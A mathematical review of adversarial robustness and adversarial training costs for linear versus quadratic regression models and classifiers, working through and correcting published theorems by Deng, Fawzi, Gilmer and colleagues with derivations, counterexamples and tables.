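H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the coefficients. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as the coefficients change. The vector Φ measures how strongly the attack pushes on the coefficients. To compute it, one finds the most damaging direction at each training point, calculates how a step in that direction changes the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficients, and averages over the points.

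The proof uses Danskin's theorem, which lets us hold the worst perturbation fixed when differentiating the worst-case loss with respect to the coefficients. The proof requires a smooth loss, a single well-defined minimum and a loss gradient that is nonzero at every training input. The linear model fails the last condition if its coefficients are all zero, because its gradient is then zero everywhere.

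Ordinary training has already minimised the loss on unperturbed data, so a small shift in the coefficients from adversarial training raises that loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. The increase is about ½ε² times the squared length of the influence, weighted by H, so doubling the budget ε quadruples it.

Deng and colleagues tested the approximation on a linear regression with 500 samples, two standard Gaussian inputs and the true relationship y = 2x₁ − 3.4x₂, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They ran adversarial training numerically for ε between about 0.04 and 0.12, and the error of the approximation shrank as ε decreased.

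The influence function approximation is still rough at those budgets. With unlimited data, adversarial training only shortens the weight vector in this example, so the exact shift is easy to compute. Per unit of ε, the vector shortens by 0.149 at ε = 0.12 and by 0.135 at ε = 0.04, while the approximation gives 0.100. They differ because even at ε = 0.04 the attack can move the output by 0.20, twice the standard deviation of the noise. The approximation becomes accurate only when the attack moves the output by much less than a typical residual.

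### The published theorem

Theorem 5.1 of Deng and colleagues compares the two models, both without a constant, on the truth y = β₁ᵀx + (β₂ᵀx)² + ξ. It covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks whose budget is ε times the average input length in the same norm. The linear model has the higher cost if

(‖β₂‖²σ_x² − √(2/π)σ_ξ)² > (2/π)σ_ξ² (1 + 2mσ_x²)/max{σ_x², 1},

and the lower cost if

(‖β₂‖²σ_x² + √(2/π)σ_ξ)² < (3/2π)σ_ξ² (1 + mσ_x² − 2σ_x² log m)/min{1, ¾σ_x²}.

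Both statements hold up to a sampling error of order ε²√(m²/n), so they are informative only when n is much larger than m². The quantity √(2/π)σ_ξ is the average absolute value of the label noise.

For σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the conditions reduce to limits on ‖β₂‖², the strength of the true curvature. The linear model has the higher cost if ‖β₂‖² exceeds 0.80(√(1 + 2m) + 1), and the lower cost if ‖β₂‖² is less than 0.80(√(1 + m − 2 log m) − 1). Both limits grow roughly like √m, so if they were right, adding input dimensions would steadily favour the linear model.

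The July 2020 conference proceedings and the preprint contain the same theorem. Both print σ_ε² in the small-curvature condition, which must be a misprint for the label-noise variance σ_ξ². Deng and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2020 and have not revised it since. The paper's proceedings page shows no erratum.

### Deriving the two costs

The costs can be worked out directly for large n. Let δ = ε·E‖x‖ be the ℓ2 budget, where E denotes an average over inputs and noise. With half the squared error as the loss, as in the proofs of Deng and colleagues, a small attack raises the average loss by

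δP, where P = E[|r|‖∇f(x)‖].

Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus δP. Near its minimum, the ordinary loss grows like half the H-weighted square of the coefficient shift. Let g be the vector of derivatives of P with respect to the coefficients. Balancing the two effects gives a shift of −δH⁻¹g, and so

cost = ½δ² gᵀH⁻¹g.

For the linear model, H is σ_x² times the identity matrix, and the residual at the best coefficients is η = (β₂ᵀx)² + ξ, misfit plus noise. Since P is E|r| times ‖β‖, a change in β can affect it through either factor. The effect through the residual averages to zero, because inputs x and −x are equally likely and give the same η. The effect through ‖β‖ leaves g = E|η|β₁/‖β₁‖, a vector of length E|η|. Hence

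linear cost = ½δ²(E|η|)²/σ_x².

Theorem 5.2 of Deng and colleagues omits the factor ½ from this result, so it gives the increase in squared error. The factor is the same for both models and cancels when they are compared.

For the quadratic model, the residual at the best coefficients is the noise ξ alone. Because ξ is symmetric around zero and independent of x, the effect through the residual again averages to zero. What remains is E|ξ| times the derivative of the average gradient length E‖∇f‖. Hence

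quadratic cost = ½δ²(E|ξ|)²c,

where c is the squared length of the parameter gradient of E‖∇f‖, weighted by H⁻¹. Apart from c, everything here is known, and the comparison comes down to how large c can be.

### Why dimension does not raise the ratio

We first consider a quadratic model that includes a constant, written as a linear combination of the uncorrelated functions h of mean square 1 used earlier for the noise slopes. H is then the identity matrix, so c is a sum of squares with one term per function.

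Adding a small multiple of h to the model changes the length of its gradient at x by the same multiple of u(x)·∇h(x), where u(x) is the unit vector in the direction of ∇f(x). Therefore

c = sum over all h of (E[u·∇h])².

The number of functions grows like m²/2, so one might expect c to grow with m too. But the gradients ∇h of different functions are orthogonal on average. The gradients of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, for example, have the inner product x₂x₃, which averages to zero. Bessel's inequality states that the squared projections of a vector onto orthogonal directions add up to no more than its squared length. It holds for averages over inputs as well, and since u has length 1 everywhere,

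sum over all h of (E[u·∇h])²/E‖∇h‖² ≤ E‖u‖² = 1.

The mean squared gradient E‖∇h‖² is 1/σ_x² for a first-degree function and 2/σ_x² for a square or cross term. No denominator exceeds 2/σ_x², so

c ≤ 2/σ_x².

Each further dimension adds functions, but they all share the same unit vector u.

Removing the constant, as Deng and colleagues do, can only lower c. The quantity gᵀH⁻¹g is the maximum of (change in P)²/(mean square of the added function) over all functions the model can add, and removing the constant leaves fewer such functions.

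The linear model's residual is also at least as large on average as the noise. For any misfit b, the average of |b + ξ| and |b − ξ| is at least |ξ|, and the two signs of ξ are equally likely, so E|η| ≥ E|ξ|. Combining the two inequalities gives

quadratic cost/linear cost = cσ_x²(E|ξ|)²/(E|η|)² ≤ 2.

An ℓ∞ attack gives the same bound if every entry of β₁ is nonzero. The unit vector u then becomes a vector of m signs, with squared length m. This multiplies both the linear cost and the upper limit on the quadratic cost by m.

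### When the quadratic model does pay more

The ratio has two factors. The first, (E|ξ|)²/(E|η|)², is close to 1 when the curvature is weak compared with the noise, and falls towards zero as the curvature grows. The second, cσ_x², depends on the directions in which the true function's gradient points.

If β₁ is much longer than the curved part of the gradient, u points along β₁ at almost every input. Then only the first-degree function in that direction contributes to c, and cσ_x² = 1. In that case, adversarial training harms the linear model at least as much as the quadratic one.

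Let z be the input coordinate along β₂. If β₁ is negligible, u points along β₂ where z is positive and in the opposite direction where z is negative. The cross terms contribute nothing, and the first-degree functions also contribute nothing because the two directions cancel. The remaining function is (z² − σ_x²)/(√2σ_x²), whose derivative along β₂ is √2z/σ_x². Multiplied by the sign of z, this derivative averages √2·√(2/π)/σ_x, and the square of that average is 4/(πσ_x²).

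A model without a constant can't add z² − σ_x² exactly. The best it can do is z² minus 1/(m + 1) times the sum of the other squared coordinates, which has a mean square of 2σ_x⁴(m + 2)/(m + 1) instead of 2σ_x⁴. For weak curvature and negligible β₁, the ratio of the costs is therefore

(4/π)(m + 1)/(m + 2).

The ratio is 0.95 for two inputs and 1.26 for 100, and it levels off at 1.27. With three or more inputs, adversarial training harms the quadratic model more than the linear one, but by at most 27 per cent in this case.

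Intermediate values of β₁ can raise the ratio slightly further. The table gives cσ_x² for m = 100, with the length of β₁ given relative to the root-mean-square slope of the curved part, 2σ_x‖β₂‖². When the curvature is weak compared with the noise, these values also equal the ratio of the costs.

| Length of β₁ relative to the curved slope | Angle between β₁ and β₂ | Quadratic cost ÷ linear cost, weak curvature |
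|---|---|---|
| very small | any | 1.26 |
| 0.4 | right angle | 1.33 |
| 1 | right angle | 1.26 |
| 1 | parallel | 0.93 |
| very large | any | 1.00 |

The general limit of two is loose here because the true function curves in only one direction. A true function proportional to ‖x‖², with a negligible linear part, comes much closer to the limit. If the models include a constant, cσ_x² is then 1.99 for m = 100.

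In the example with 100 inputs used for the break-even budget, β₁ and β₂ were at right angles, each with length 0.5. With unlimited data and a budget of 1 per cent of the average input length, adversarial training raises the squared loss on clean data by about 0.0074 for the linear model and 0.0080 for the quadratic one. The increase is about 7 per cent larger for the quadratic model, or 13 per cent larger if both models include a constant. An attack of the same size on the ordinarily trained models raises their losses by more than ten times these amounts.

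In the small example with β₁ = (3, 4) and β₂ = (1, 1), the order reverses. The linear model's average absolute residual is 2.30, compared with 0.80 for the quadratic model, and adversarial training harms the quadratic model about a tenth as much as the linear one.

If both models include a constant, the curvature is weak, and β₁ and β₂ are at right angles, adversarial training hurts the quadratic model more than the linear one when ‖β₁‖²σ_x² is below 2σ_ξ². The threshold is the same for damage under a small attack, because the average gradient length and the average residual determine both comparisons.

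The limit of two fails if the truth has no linear part (β₁ = 0). The best linear model without a constant then predicts zero everywhere. An attack can't change that prediction, so adversarial training leaves the linear model unchanged and its cost is zero, but it still flattens the quadratic model's curve. Similarly, if ‖β₁‖ is below about δE|η|/σ_x², adversarial training shrinks the linear weights to zero, and a larger budget has no further effect on them. This threshold is about 0.08 when σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, δ = 0.1 and the curvature is weak.

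### The faulty step in the proof

Deng and colleagues also reduce the quadratic model's cost to the squared length of an average vector. For each input x there is a vector w(x) that measures how the attack at x pushes on the coefficients, and the cost depends on ‖E[w]‖². To bound it from above, the appendix uses Jensen's inequality, by which the squared length of an average is at most the average squared length:

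‖E[w]‖² ≤ E‖w‖².

This step is valid, but for the lower bound they write only "By similar argument" and use a quantity derived from E‖w‖² as a lower bound on ‖E[w]‖². Jensen's inequality doesn't allow this, because vectors that point in different directions can cancel, and their average may be much shorter than any of them.

The cancellation is nearly complete for the cross terms. Suppose the true function's gradient points along the first coordinate at every input. In the appendix's basis of coordinates, halved squares and products, and leaving out the common factor E|ξ|, w(x) has entries 1 for x₁, x₁ for x₁²/2, and x₂, …, x_m for the products of x₁ with the other coordinates. Its squared length is 1 + ‖x‖², which averages 101 for m = 100 and σ_x = 1. But every entry except the first has mean zero, so the average vector is (1, 0, …, 0), with length 1.

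The small-curvature condition in Theorem 5.1 therefore grows with m, while the quantity it is meant to bound does not. For m = 100 and σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the condition amounts to assuming that c is at least about 92, but its true value is at most 2.

The same proof contains two smaller errors. First, the appendix swaps the eigenvalues of H in its bounds on gᵀH⁻¹g. The upper bound should have the smallest eigenvalue in the denominator, and the lower bound should have the largest. (The paper's Theorem 5.3, an upper bound for general regression models, correctly uses the smallest.) Second, the appendix treats H as diagonal, but its off-diagonal entries are not all zero, since the average product of x₁²/2 and x₂²/2 is σ_x⁴/4.

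A counterexample shows that the conclusion fails as well as the proof. Let σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, ‖β₂‖² = 3 and m = 100, with any nonzero β₁. The left side of the small-curvature condition is (3 + 0.798)² = 14.4. The right side is

(3/2π)(1 + 100 − 2 log 100)/0.75 = 58.4.

The linear model's cost is at least seven times the quadratic model's, even though the condition holds and, by the theorem, the linear model should have the lower cost for large n. The average of η = (β₂ᵀx)² + ξ is 3, so E|η| is at least 3, and the linear cost is at least ½δ² × 9. The quadratic cost is at most ½δ² × (2/π) × 2 ≈ ½δ² × 1.27.

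That figure uses only the inequalities. Numerical integration gives E|η| = 3.25. With that value, adversarial training harms the linear model about 13 times as much as the quadratic one if β₁ is very short, and about 17 times as much if β₁ is very long.

The table below compares the published limits on ‖β₂‖² with the direct calculation, again for σ_x = σ_ξ = 1 and large n. The last column applies to a very short β₁ and a budget small enough that the linear model keeps its weights.

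| Inputs m | Theorem 5.1: linear model pays less below | Theorem 5.1: linear model pays more above | Direct calculation: costs are equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 36.5 | 0.32 |

The discrepancy widens with dimension. For m = 1,000 and ‖β₂‖² = 20, the theorem implies that adversarial training harms the linear model less than the quadratic one, but the harm to the linear model is actually more than 300 times as large.

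The large-curvature part of the theorem still holds, but it needs a different proof. The right side of that condition always exceeds (2/π)σ_ξ², the square of E|ξ|, so the condition can hold only if ‖β₂‖²σ_x² is more than twice E|ξ|. Since E|η| is at least ‖β₂‖²σ_x², the linear model's cost is then more than ½δ² × 4(E|ξ|)²/σ_x². The quadratic model's cost is at most ½δ² × 2(E|ξ|)²/σ_x², so the linear model's cost is more than twice as large.

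Adversarial training hurts the linear model at least slightly more than the quadratic one under a much weaker condition, namely that ‖β₂‖²σ_x² exceeds √2E|ξ|, or about 1.13σ_ξ. This holds in any dimension.

Deng and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a richer model class does not necessarily have a smaller adversarial cost. This still holds in the running example, where the quadratic model's adversarial cost can be up to about a third higher than the linear model's. The increase occurs when the true function's nonlinearity is small relative to the noise. High dimension does not cause the increase.

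### Label noise in a finite sample

Noise and dimension do matter together when n is limited, because the quadratic model fits some of the label noise, which adds slope in proportion to m²/n. This extra slope doesn't help predict new data, so removing some of it improves the predictions.

Adversarial training can therefore lower the loss on unperturbed data at first. Take the earlier case of 100 inputs, 100,000 samples, σ_x = σ_ξ = 1 and a linear truth with ‖β₁‖ = 1. A leading-order calculation gives the following average changes in half the squared loss on new data:

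quadratic: −0.081δ + 0.32δ²

linear: −0.0008δ + 0.32δ².

The negative terms arise because adversarial training shrinks the fitted noise. Their size is δE|ξ|σ_ξ²/(nσ_x²‖β₁‖) times (m − 1)(m + 2) for the quadratic model and times m − 1 for the linear one. The positive terms are those derived above for large samples, and they are equal for the two models here because the true function has no curvature.

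On this estimate, adversarial training improves the quadratic model's accuracy for budgets up to about 0.25, or 2.5 per cent of the typical input length, but improves the linear model's only up to about 0.0025. Fitted noise therefore makes adversarial training less harmful to the quadratic model's accuracy than to the linear model's, the opposite of what the small-curvature part of Theorem 5.1 would suggest.

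The empirical cost that Deng and colleagues define can't show this gain because it keeps only the term in the squared coefficient shift, which is never negative. Keeping only that term is accurate when the ordinarily trained coefficients also minimise the loss on the evaluation data, but they don't when the training set is finite.

### Adding inputs to a linear model

A model can also become richer by using more of the available inputs. Deng and colleagues took earlier experiments to suggest that the adversarial cost first rises and then falls as a model's capacity grows, and they derive such a pattern for linear regression in Corollary 5.1.

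In this setting the truth is linear in M independent inputs, with coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian, but the model uses only m of them. The omitted inputs act as additional noise, so the residual has an average variance of (M − m)σ_x² + σ_ξ². The squared budget grows almost in proportion to m, because it is relative to the length of the inputs that the model uses. For all but the smallest m, the cost is therefore close to a constant times

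m[(M − m)σ_x² + σ_ξ²].

This is a parabola with its peak at m = (M + σ_ξ²/σ_x²)/2. When the noise variance is comparable to that of one input, the cost is highest when the model uses about half of the inputs. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 1/σ_x², because the appendix computes the average input length as if σ_x were 1. This doesn't move the peak.)

The rise is entirely due to the growing budget. With a fixed ℓ2 budget δ, the factor m disappears, and each additional input lowers the cost by reducing the residual. For M = 100 and σ_x = σ_ξ = 1, the costs in plain squared error are:

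| Inputs used | Cost ÷ ε², relative budget | Cost ÷ δ², fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 64 |
| 10 | 551 | 58 |
| 50 | 1,607 | 32 |
| 90 | 627 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.64 |

A quadratic model adds squares and products of the inputs a linear model already uses, so the budget stays the same. Nothing in this comparison therefore corresponds to the rising half of the parabola.

Deng and colleagues also simulated a model that contains squares but no cross terms. In their Example 5.1, the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the model uses each included input x_j and (x_j/2)². They used 5,000 samples and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, varied the number of features up to 10, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. Adversarial training generally hurt the model less as they added features, though not at every step.

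They explain the fall with Theorem 5.3, whose upper bound is a product of several factors. One is the mean squared residual, which shrinks as the model includes more of the truth. The values they give for the factors that depend on the basis functions don't change with the number of features.

The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products is 1/180 for two or more inputs, not 1/5 or more as stated, and the mean squared size of the derivative matrix is between 1 and 1.25, not exactly 1. Both factors still stay bounded as m grows, and the argument relies on this.

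The bound also contains the squared average input length, which the example leaves out. If that length is measured over only the included inputs, as in Corollary 5.1, it grows with m, so the bound may not fall. One would expect the simulated decline under a fixed budget, because a better fit leaves smaller residuals for adversarial training to trade against slope.

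## When is a quadratic classifier the more robust of the two?

If two classifiers are equally accurate, the one whose decision boundary lies farther from typical inputs is more robust. A linear classifier's boundary can be far from typical inputs only if the two classes have clearly different means. A quadratic classifier can also use differences in spread and correlation, so it can do well on data where the means nearly coincide. On other data, this flexibility moves the boundary closer to the inputs.

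### Two upper bounds on robustness

Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit for each kind of classifier. Let ρ be the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, their measure of robustness. All inputs have length at most B, the classes + and − make up shares p₊ and p₋ of the data, and err is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier f(x) = βᵀx + b, with |b| ≤ B‖β‖ to rule out trivial classifiers that give every input the same answer,

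ρ ≤ ‖p₊μ₊ − p₋μ₋‖ + B(|p₊ − p₋| + 4err),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. With equally large classes and no errors, the right side is half the distance between the means.

The quadratic bound covers classifiers of the form f(x) = xᵀAx, with no linear term and no constant. The matrix A must have eigenvalues of both signs, since otherwise the score never changes sign. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues may differ in absolute size by at most a factor K. Then

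ρ ≤ 2√(K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖\* + 2KB²err).

Here C₊ and C₋ are the second-moment matrices, whose entries are the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ within each class. In this formula ‖·‖\* stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. (Fawzi and colleagues print B where their proof needs B². The slip makes no difference in their experiments, where B = 1.)

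Both bounds follow from the average size of the score, |f(x)|. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the true class. Then |f(x)| equals yf(x) on a correctly classified input and yf(x) + 2|f(x)| on a misclassified one, so the average of |f(x)| is at most the average of yf(x) plus 2err times the largest possible |f(x)|.

For the linear classifier, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖β‖. The average of yf(x) is βᵀ(p₊μ₊ − p₋μ₋) + b(p₊ − p₋), and the inner product is at most ‖β‖‖p₊μ₊ − p₋μ₋‖. The largest score is at most 2B‖β‖. Dividing by ‖β‖ gives the bound.

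For the quadratic classifier, we need to convert the score into a distance. Suppose f(x) is positive and the most negative eigenvalue of A is −ν. Moving x a distance s along the corresponding eigenvector, in the direction that increases the absolute value of x's component along it, lowers the score by at least νs². A step of √(f(x)/ν) is therefore enough to reach the boundary. If f(x) is negative, the same argument works with the largest positive eigenvalue. The average of y·xᵀAx is the trace of A(p₊C₊ − p₋C₋), which is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of A times the nuclear norm in the bound. The factor K comes from the ratio of the extreme eigenvalues, and the square root comes from the step length.

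The factor 2 in front of the root is unnecessary. Fawzi and colleagues split the average into four cases, one for each combination of class and correctness, and the inequality that recombines them introduces this factor. Applying Jensen's inequality once to all inputs together gives the same bound without the 2, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. This improvement comes from a direct calculation and is not a published correction.

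### A four-pixel example

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the bounds with images of a single line. In the smallest version each image has 2 × 2 pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right. Class + contains vertical lines and class − horizontal ones. A small amount a is added to every pixel in class + and subtracted from every pixel in class −. For a = 0.05, the four images are:

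| Image | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, left | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Vertical, right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Horizontal, top | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Horizontal, bottom | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.1 | −1 |

The linear score is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1. It has the right sign for all four images, but it measures only overall brightness. Subtracting 0.05 from every pixel of a vertical image, a change of length 0.1, brings its score to zero. No other linear classifier that classifies all four images correctly does better on average, because the class means differ by 0.1 in every pixel, a distance of 0.2, and the theorem therefore limits ρ to 0.1.

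The quadratic score is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, which factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). The added brightness cancels within each bracket. To reach the boundary, an attacker must make one bracket zero, for instance by changing both x₂ and x₃ to 0.55 in the first image. That change has length 1/√2, or about 0.71, for any value of a. It is about seven times the distance for the linear classifier at a = 0.05, and the ratio grows without limit as a shrinks.

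No accurate classifier could be much more robust here. Every vertical image is 1.428 away from every horizontal one, and an accurate classifier must have a boundary that crosses the line between them. The distances from the two images to the boundary therefore sum to at most 1.428, so ρ is at most 0.714 for any such classifier.

The quadratic classifier is more robust here even though its gradient is steeper. At each of the four images, its gradient has length 2, compared with 1 for the linear classifier, but its score is ten times as large.

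The theorem for quadratic classifiers is much less precise. The nuclear norm of C₊ − C₋ is 2 + 8a, or 2.4, and K is 1, so the published bound is 2√1.2 ≈ 2.19. Without the unnecessary factor of 2, the bound is 1.10, still well above the true value of 0.71.

### What the bounds leave open

The two theorems show that an accurate linear classifier cannot be robust when the class means are close. An accurate quadratic classifier may be robust if the second moments differ, but the bound doesn't guarantee that one exists or that training will find it. Fawzi and colleagues state in the 2018 journal version of their paper that their result does not mean that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

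Their experiments show both outcomes. They trained support vector machines, which fit a boundary with a wide margin, on two pairs of image classes: the handwritten digits 4 and 5, with 2,000 training images, and photographs of airplanes and automobiles, with 1,000. Each image vector had length 1.

| Task | Classifier | Test error | Average distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
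| Digits | Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Digits | Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Photographs | Linear | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Photographs | Quadratic | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Photographs | Cubic | 15.0% | 0.04 |

On the digits, the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one, and its boundary was more than twice as far away. On the photographs, it was also more accurate, but its boundary was slightly closer. The search for the shortest perturbation can overestimate these distances. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

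Fawzi and colleagues compare the measured distances with only the parts of their bounds that don't depend on the error rate. Those parts are 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs for linear classifiers, and 1.4 and 0.87 for quadratic ones with K = 1. But the error term, 4err, is too large to leave out. The linear classifier misclassified 4.8 per cent of the training digits and 14.5 per cent of the training photographs, so including the term raises its bounds to at least 0.33 and 0.64. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the linear classifier was so fragile on the photographs.

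The experiments support the claim that flexibility can help, but the quadratic bounds are too loose to be informative. If a classifier fits every training label, its boundary is no farther from each training image than the nearest image of the other class. The quadratic classifier fitted all the digits, so its boundary could be at most 0.72 from the images on average, about half the bound of 1.4.

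### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study a task in which both classes have the same mean. Each input lies on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, in m = 500 dimensions, and the classifier has to determine which one.

A linear classifier does barely better than guessing on this task. In high dimension, a single coordinate of a random point is nearly Gaussian, with variance 1/m on the inner sphere and 1.69/m on the outer one. The best linear classifier sets a threshold on one such coordinate, and its error rate is about 47 per cent.

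The quadratic score ‖x‖²/1.15² − 1 classifies every input correctly. Its boundary is halfway between the spheres, at a distance of 0.15 from every input. No perfect classifier has a larger average distance, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. The quadratic theorem of Fawzi and colleagues doesn't cover this classifier, because it needs a constant term and its eigenvalues all have the same sign.

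Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that can represent it. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output is the sum of these squares, multiplied by a learned scalar, plus a constant. After a rotation of the input from x to z, the sign of the output is the sign of

Σαᵢzᵢ² − 1.

The 500 numbers αᵢ depend on the learned weights. An inner point that lies along direction i has a score of αᵢ − 1, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. The corresponding outer point has a score of 1.69αᵢ − 1, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69 ≈ 0.592. If all the αᵢ lie in this range, every other point is classified correctly too, because its score is a weighted average of the scores along the axes.

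With a fresh random sample at each step, 50 million in all, training reached a perfect solution. With a fixed training set of one million samples, it did not. Gilmer and colleagues tested the second network on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. Yet 325 of the 500 αᵢ were outside the allowed range, and from these values they estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure in the same paper gives 394 wrong values and a rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

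The network also learns the rotation, so it can represent any product of two inputs, and its score has about 125,000 independent coefficients. A million samples is therefore only about eight per coefficient.

### Why random tests miss the errors

On a random inner point, each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so the sum Σαᵢzᵢ² is close to the mean of the αᵢ. Values of αᵢ that are too high offset those that are too low, and the network classifies the point correctly as long as the mean is well inside the allowed range. But an attacker can rotate the input towards a direction with a wrong αᵢ, which gives that direction more weight while keeping the input on its sphere.

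One wrong value is enough for a simple calculation. Let α₁ = 2 and let the other 499 values be 0.796, the middle of the range. An inner point is misclassified when

2z₁² + 0.796(1 − z₁²) > 1,

which requires |z₁| > 0.412. A typical |z₁| is about 0.04, and a random point exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²². Sampling will never find such a point. But from a typical inner point, an attacker needs to move only about 0.39 along the sphere to reach one, whereas two random inner points are about 1.41 apart.

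The error rate can be tiny even when every αᵢ is wrong. Suppose the first 250 αᵢ are 1.1, which is too high for the inner sphere, and the other half are 0.492, which is too low for the outer one. The mean is again 0.796. An inner point is misclassified only if its first 250 coordinates hold more than 83.6 per cent of its squared length, compared with 50 per cent on average. The probability of this is about 10⁻³⁴, but an attacker can reach such a point with a move of about 0.37.

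Gilmer and colleagues estimate the error rate by treating the score as Gaussian. They write the point as a vector of independent standard Gaussians uᵢ, divided by its length. An inner point is then misclassified when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This sum has mean Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². The Gaussian approximation is unreliable this far from the mean. It gives 10⁻⁵² instead of 7 × 10⁻²² in the example with one wrong value, and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ instead of 10⁻³⁴ in the example with two groups. An estimate such as 10⁻²⁰ therefore shows only that errors are extremely rare.

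Errors of this kind can also develop during training. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with all its αᵢ in the allowed range, so it made no errors. Further training lowered the average loss on test data, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The training loss is an average over typical points, so it can fall while individual αᵢ leave the range.

### How error rate limits distance

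Gilmer and colleagues also trained a conventional network on the spheres. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and it made no errors on 20 million random points. To attack it, they repeatedly moved an input in the direction that raised the loss, then rescaled it to its original length. This kept the input on its sphere, so its true class didn't change. Starting from points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. An attacker free to leave the sphere could cross even the ideal boundary with a step of 0.15, but the result would lie on neither sphere.

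Their main theorem limits the average distance from an inner point to the nearest misclassified inner point. For a classifier of any kind with error rate err on the inner sphere, this distance is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − err)/√m,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets of misclassified points with the same total probability, a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, is the farthest away on average. The formula is approximately the distance from the middle of the sphere to such a cap.

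For m = 500, the distance is at most about 0.10 at an error rate of 1 per cent, about 0.17 at one error in 10,000, and about 0.23 at one in 10 million. The conventional network's distance of 0.18 is somewhat below 0.23, although its error rate may be lower than one in 10 million.

A linear classifier's errors on the inner sphere form such a cap. With the best threshold, it misclassifies about 13 per cent of the inner sphere, and the average distance to the nearest error is about 0.05. No classifier with that error rate on the inner sphere is more robust, but this one also misclassifies about 81 per cent of the outer sphere.

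Gilmer and colleagues compared the theorem with 60 trained networks of three designs: the quadratic network, the conventional one, and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. When random samples contained enough errors to measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical limit for all three. At a given error rate, the quadratic network was about as robust as the others. Its advantage on this task is that it can reach an error rate of exactly zero, where the limit no longer applies.

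The theorem depends on the geometry of the sphere and doesn't carry over directly to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of inputs that contains 1 per cent of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. On such data there is room to improve robustness without first reducing the error rate.

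### Replies and follow-ups

A robust classifier for the spheres doesn't need to be quadratic. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) connect training points within a threshold distance of each other and compute new features from the resulting graph. Two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, two outer points about 1.84, and an inner and an outer point about 1.64. With a threshold of 1.49, the inner points are all connected to each other and the outer points remain isolated.

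A new point then either joins the inner group or stays alone, and a small perturbation rarely changes the outcome. Garg and colleagues prove that the features of nearly all points stay exactly the same under perturbations of up to one eighth of the gap between the spheres' radii (a limit of 0.0375 here). The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with dimension, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because outer points are generally closer to inner points than to each other.

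The perturbation in this guarantee is a quarter of the 0.15 that the ideal quadratic boundary withstands. A quadratic classifier with a single weight, c‖x‖² − 1, has no separate αᵢ to get wrong, and one sample from each sphere is enough to place its boundary. The network's errors come from having to learn many coefficients that should be equal or zero, not from squaring the inputs.

A network can also fail because it ignores some directions. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, look for large changes to an input that should alter the network's answer but don't. They trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units on spheres of radius 0.8 and 1 in 100 dimensions, using 64 million samples. Its error rate on 100,000 random points was below 10⁻⁴. But 90 units can use at most 90 directions, so at least ten of the 100 have αᵢ = 0.

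An attacker can therefore move an inner point to the outer sphere by increasing its ten ignored coordinates, without changing the output. Tang and colleagues' formula sets each ignored coordinate to √((1 − 0.8²)/10) ≈ 0.19. This moves a typical point to a radius of only about 0.97, because the formula omits the squared length that the ignored coordinates already had. A value of about 0.21 would put the point on the outer sphere.

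The condition on the αᵢ implies that ordinary adversarial examples exist for this network, since a value of zero is below the allowed range, although Tang and colleagues say they are hard to generate. If the network classifies the whole inner sphere correctly, it must also assign to the inner class any outer point whose 90 used coordinates have a combined length below 0.8. An attacker can reach such a point from a typical outer point by moving about 0.32 along the sphere. The same ignored directions therefore allow both kinds of attack.

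### Gaussian classes

When both classes are Gaussian, the most accurate classifier is quadratic if their covariance matrices differ and linear if they are the same. This classifier compares the two class densities, whose logarithms are quadratic functions of the input, and the quadratic parts cancel when the covariances are equal.

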